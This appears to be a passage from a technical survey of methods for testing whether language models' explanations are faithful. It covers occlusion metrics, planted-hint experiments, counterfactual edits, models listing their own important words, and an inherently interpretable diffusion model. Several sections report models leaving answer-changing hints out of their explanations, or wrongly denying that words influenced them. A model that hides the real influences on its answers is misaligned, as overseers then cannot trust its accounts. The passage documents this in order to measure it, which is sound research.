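Two sound metrics can conflict because they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when everything else is removed. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to an answer's score if "friends" or "people" is present, and 0.4 if "hamburger" is present.

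| Selected word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| friends | 0 | 0.4 |
| hamburger | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Hamburger" scores higher on comprehensiveness because nothing can replace it, while "friends" scores higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score by itself. Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers must justify their choice between such metrics by how the explanation will be used. In a test of shared reliance, masking the top words checks whether both outputs need them, and masking all the other words checks whether the top words are enough for both.

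The problem extends to explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four language models. On ECQA questions, the metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

### Planted cues

An investigator can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding a cue whose effect on the answer is easy to observe. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "have fun", but switches to "indigestion" when the prompt includes the line "A professor thinks the answer is indigestion". The switch shows that the answer depends on the line, regardless of what any map shows. A map of the answer that gives the line a low score would therefore be suspect. Rescoring the explanation without the line would show whether the explanation depends on it too.

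Like matching maps, shared reliance on a cue does not show that the explanation mentions the cue. The professor's line could make an explanation about greasy food much more likely without appearing in it, so the investigator has to check the explanation for the cue separately.

Recent models still often leave cues out of their explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) added hints to questions for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B and scored their explanations with a measure that is low when the explanations rarely mention concepts with a large effect on the answer. The untreated models scored 0.27 and 0.34, with wide margins of error. Asking for better explanations raised the scores to 0.48 and 0.57. Removing unmentioned hints before the model gave its final answer raised them to 0.87 and 0.92. Removal makes the answer fit the explanation by eliminating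 the hidden influence, so this gain does not mean that the models became better at reporting what influenced them.

Other papers use the results of such experiments as training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) removes parts of prompts, such as "Hint: B", and trains a model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. *Did the Model Use That?* similarly trains models on labels derived from their own answers with and without each piece of information.

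### Counterfactual edits and mentions

Planted hints are usually strong, whereas the Counterfactual Edits test described earlier inserts ordinary words and checks whether explanations mention those that change the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this test. An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes, and the test treats a shift in probability from 49% to 51% as important but ignores one from 1% to 49%.

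Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test, measures the change in all the answer probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the edit, its impact is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| ,$$

which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. The test's score is the correlation, over many edits, between this impact and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. In one example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" had an impact of 0.7 on whether the horses were scrawny, and the new explanation said that they were joyous and therefore not scrawny.

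Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 base models, giving them 20 human-written examples to imitate. The table shows results for explanations written after the answer. "Omitted" is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation did not mention.

| Model | E-SNLI: omitted | E-SNLI: correlation | ECQA: omitted | ECQA: correlation | ComVE: omitted | ComVE: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
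| 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 | 30.4% | 0.047 | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| 13B | 39.4% | 0.227 | 28.6% | 0.055 | 82.0% | 0.036 |
| 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 | 24.1% | 0.083 | 70.0% | 0.172 |

Explanations on ECQA omitted the fewest important words, but only because they repeated so much of the question. The correlation shows that they were barely more likely to mention an important word than an unimportant one.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) show in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that the correlation has its own weakness, because it depends on how often the edits affect the answer. Suppose that explanations mention 60% of the words that change the answer and 20% of those that do not. In the version that records only whether the answer changed, the correlation is 0.41 if half of the edits change the answer, but 0.21 if there is one such edit for every 20 that have no effect, even though the explanations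 are equally informative in both cases. The paper therefore proposes a score based on the two percentages, measured at different levels of detail. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger models did better on every metric in the study.

These tests count mentions, so an illogical explanation can pass if it contains the right words, and a synonym can count as an omission. To test shared reliance, an investigator could instead correlate each edit's effect on the answer with its effect on the explanation's log-probability. For the five words in the table of single-word falls, that correlation is only 0.22. This method again compares two occlusion maps, but inserting words leaves no gaps in the text.

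Some researchers ask the model to propose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to change a text just enough to reverse their own prediction, then classify the edited text. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking the model to identify its reasons first made the edits look more like human choices but less likely to reverse the prediction. A convincing choice of words was therefore not a reliable sign that those words drove the answer.

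### Asking the model which words mattered

Models can also list the important words themselves, and researchers can test the list by removing those words. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, replaced the listed words with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again in a new conversation, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the list was complete, the model should no longer be able to answer. Llama 2 70B usually passed on two of the four tasks, one about whether one text implies another and one about where people are. Mistral 7B did much better than the other models on film reviews. The test does not limit the list's length, so a model could pass by naming every word, although Madsen and colleagues did not observe this.

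In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to score how much each word in a pair of database records, such as two descriptions of a camera, affected their decision about whether the records matched. Across ten datasets, the scores often changed with the prompt and poorly predicted the effects of removing words. Methods that altered the records and observed the model's decisions were more reliable but needed much more computation.

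In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the deletion test described above. They removed each word of a prompt in turn and rescored the model's whole response, both reasoning and answer. They counted a word as influential if removing it changed the average log-probability per token by at least 0.1, which makes a typical token about 10% more or less likely. They then asked the same model whether removing the word would change the claims or numbers in the response. Across two Qwen 3.5 and two Gemma 3 models, the answer was no for between 9.1% and 68.0% of the influential words, depending on the model and dataset.

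Jiang and colleagues call this a contradiction, but the measurement and the question differ. A word can make the wording of a response less likely without changing its claims, in which case the denial is correct. Another of their experiments measured the influence of earlier words on the next word. Human annotators agreed that 87% of 150 words one model had dismissed were superfluous to the reasoning, and other language models also largely agreed with the models' verdicts. The models may have been judging which words ought to matter, as any reader could, without access to what had influenced them.

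When Jiang and colleagues blocked the most influential word that the model had called irrelevant and generated the response again, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by up to 8.9 percentage points. Because each response combines reasoning and answer, the study does not show whether both depend on the same words. Scoring the two parts separately would test for shared reliance.

### Models trained to handle missing words

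Developers can make masked inputs familiar by including them in training. Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model that Nguyen examined, learned to fill in text in which random tokens had been replaced with a mask token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it and define a faithful attribution by two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of an intervention on the output. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change and $\Delta$ the observed one, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$ for a stated tolerance $\xi$.
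- **Validity:** the intervention is of a kind that the model was trained to handle.

Under this definition, faithfulness is a prediction that anyone with access to the model can check. The claim is also specific to the type of change, because scores may predict the effect of masking one token but not of rewriting a sentence. Most language models have not learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information, so deletion tests on them are likely to violate the second condition. Replacing a token with the mask token satisfies that condition for Steerling-8B.

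The model's input maps come from Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline, which solves only part of the problem. In training, a token is either masked or present, so the model was trained on only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, not on the mixtures of the two embeddings in between. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as consisting of states that the model was trained on, but this is true only of its ends.

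A valid baseline does not guarantee agreement either. For the product $x_1x_2$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing both features, but the prediction for removing just one is off by ½. They would therefore fail the agreement condition for single deletions at any tolerance below ½, even if zero perfectly represented an absent feature.

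The paper's strongest evidence concerns Steerling-8B's concept layer rather than its input maps. The model passes its predictions through this layer, which has more than 33,000 named concepts, and each output token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from these concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Four metrics, such as how well the model detects the concepts and how much of the output they account for, improved as the researchers used more computing power. The model's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. All four metrics test the concept layer, so they do not show how well the input maps predict the effects of masking tokens.

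An investigator could check this directly by masking tokens in Steerling-8B's prompts and comparing the observed changes with the scores. The same prompt masks would suit a cross-output deletion test. However, a diffusion model does not directly give the probability of a whole text, so the researchers estimate a bound on it by masking the text at random many times. Small falls in an explanation's log-probability could therefore be sampling noise, which the investigator can reduce by using the same random masks on the explanation before and after altering the prompt.
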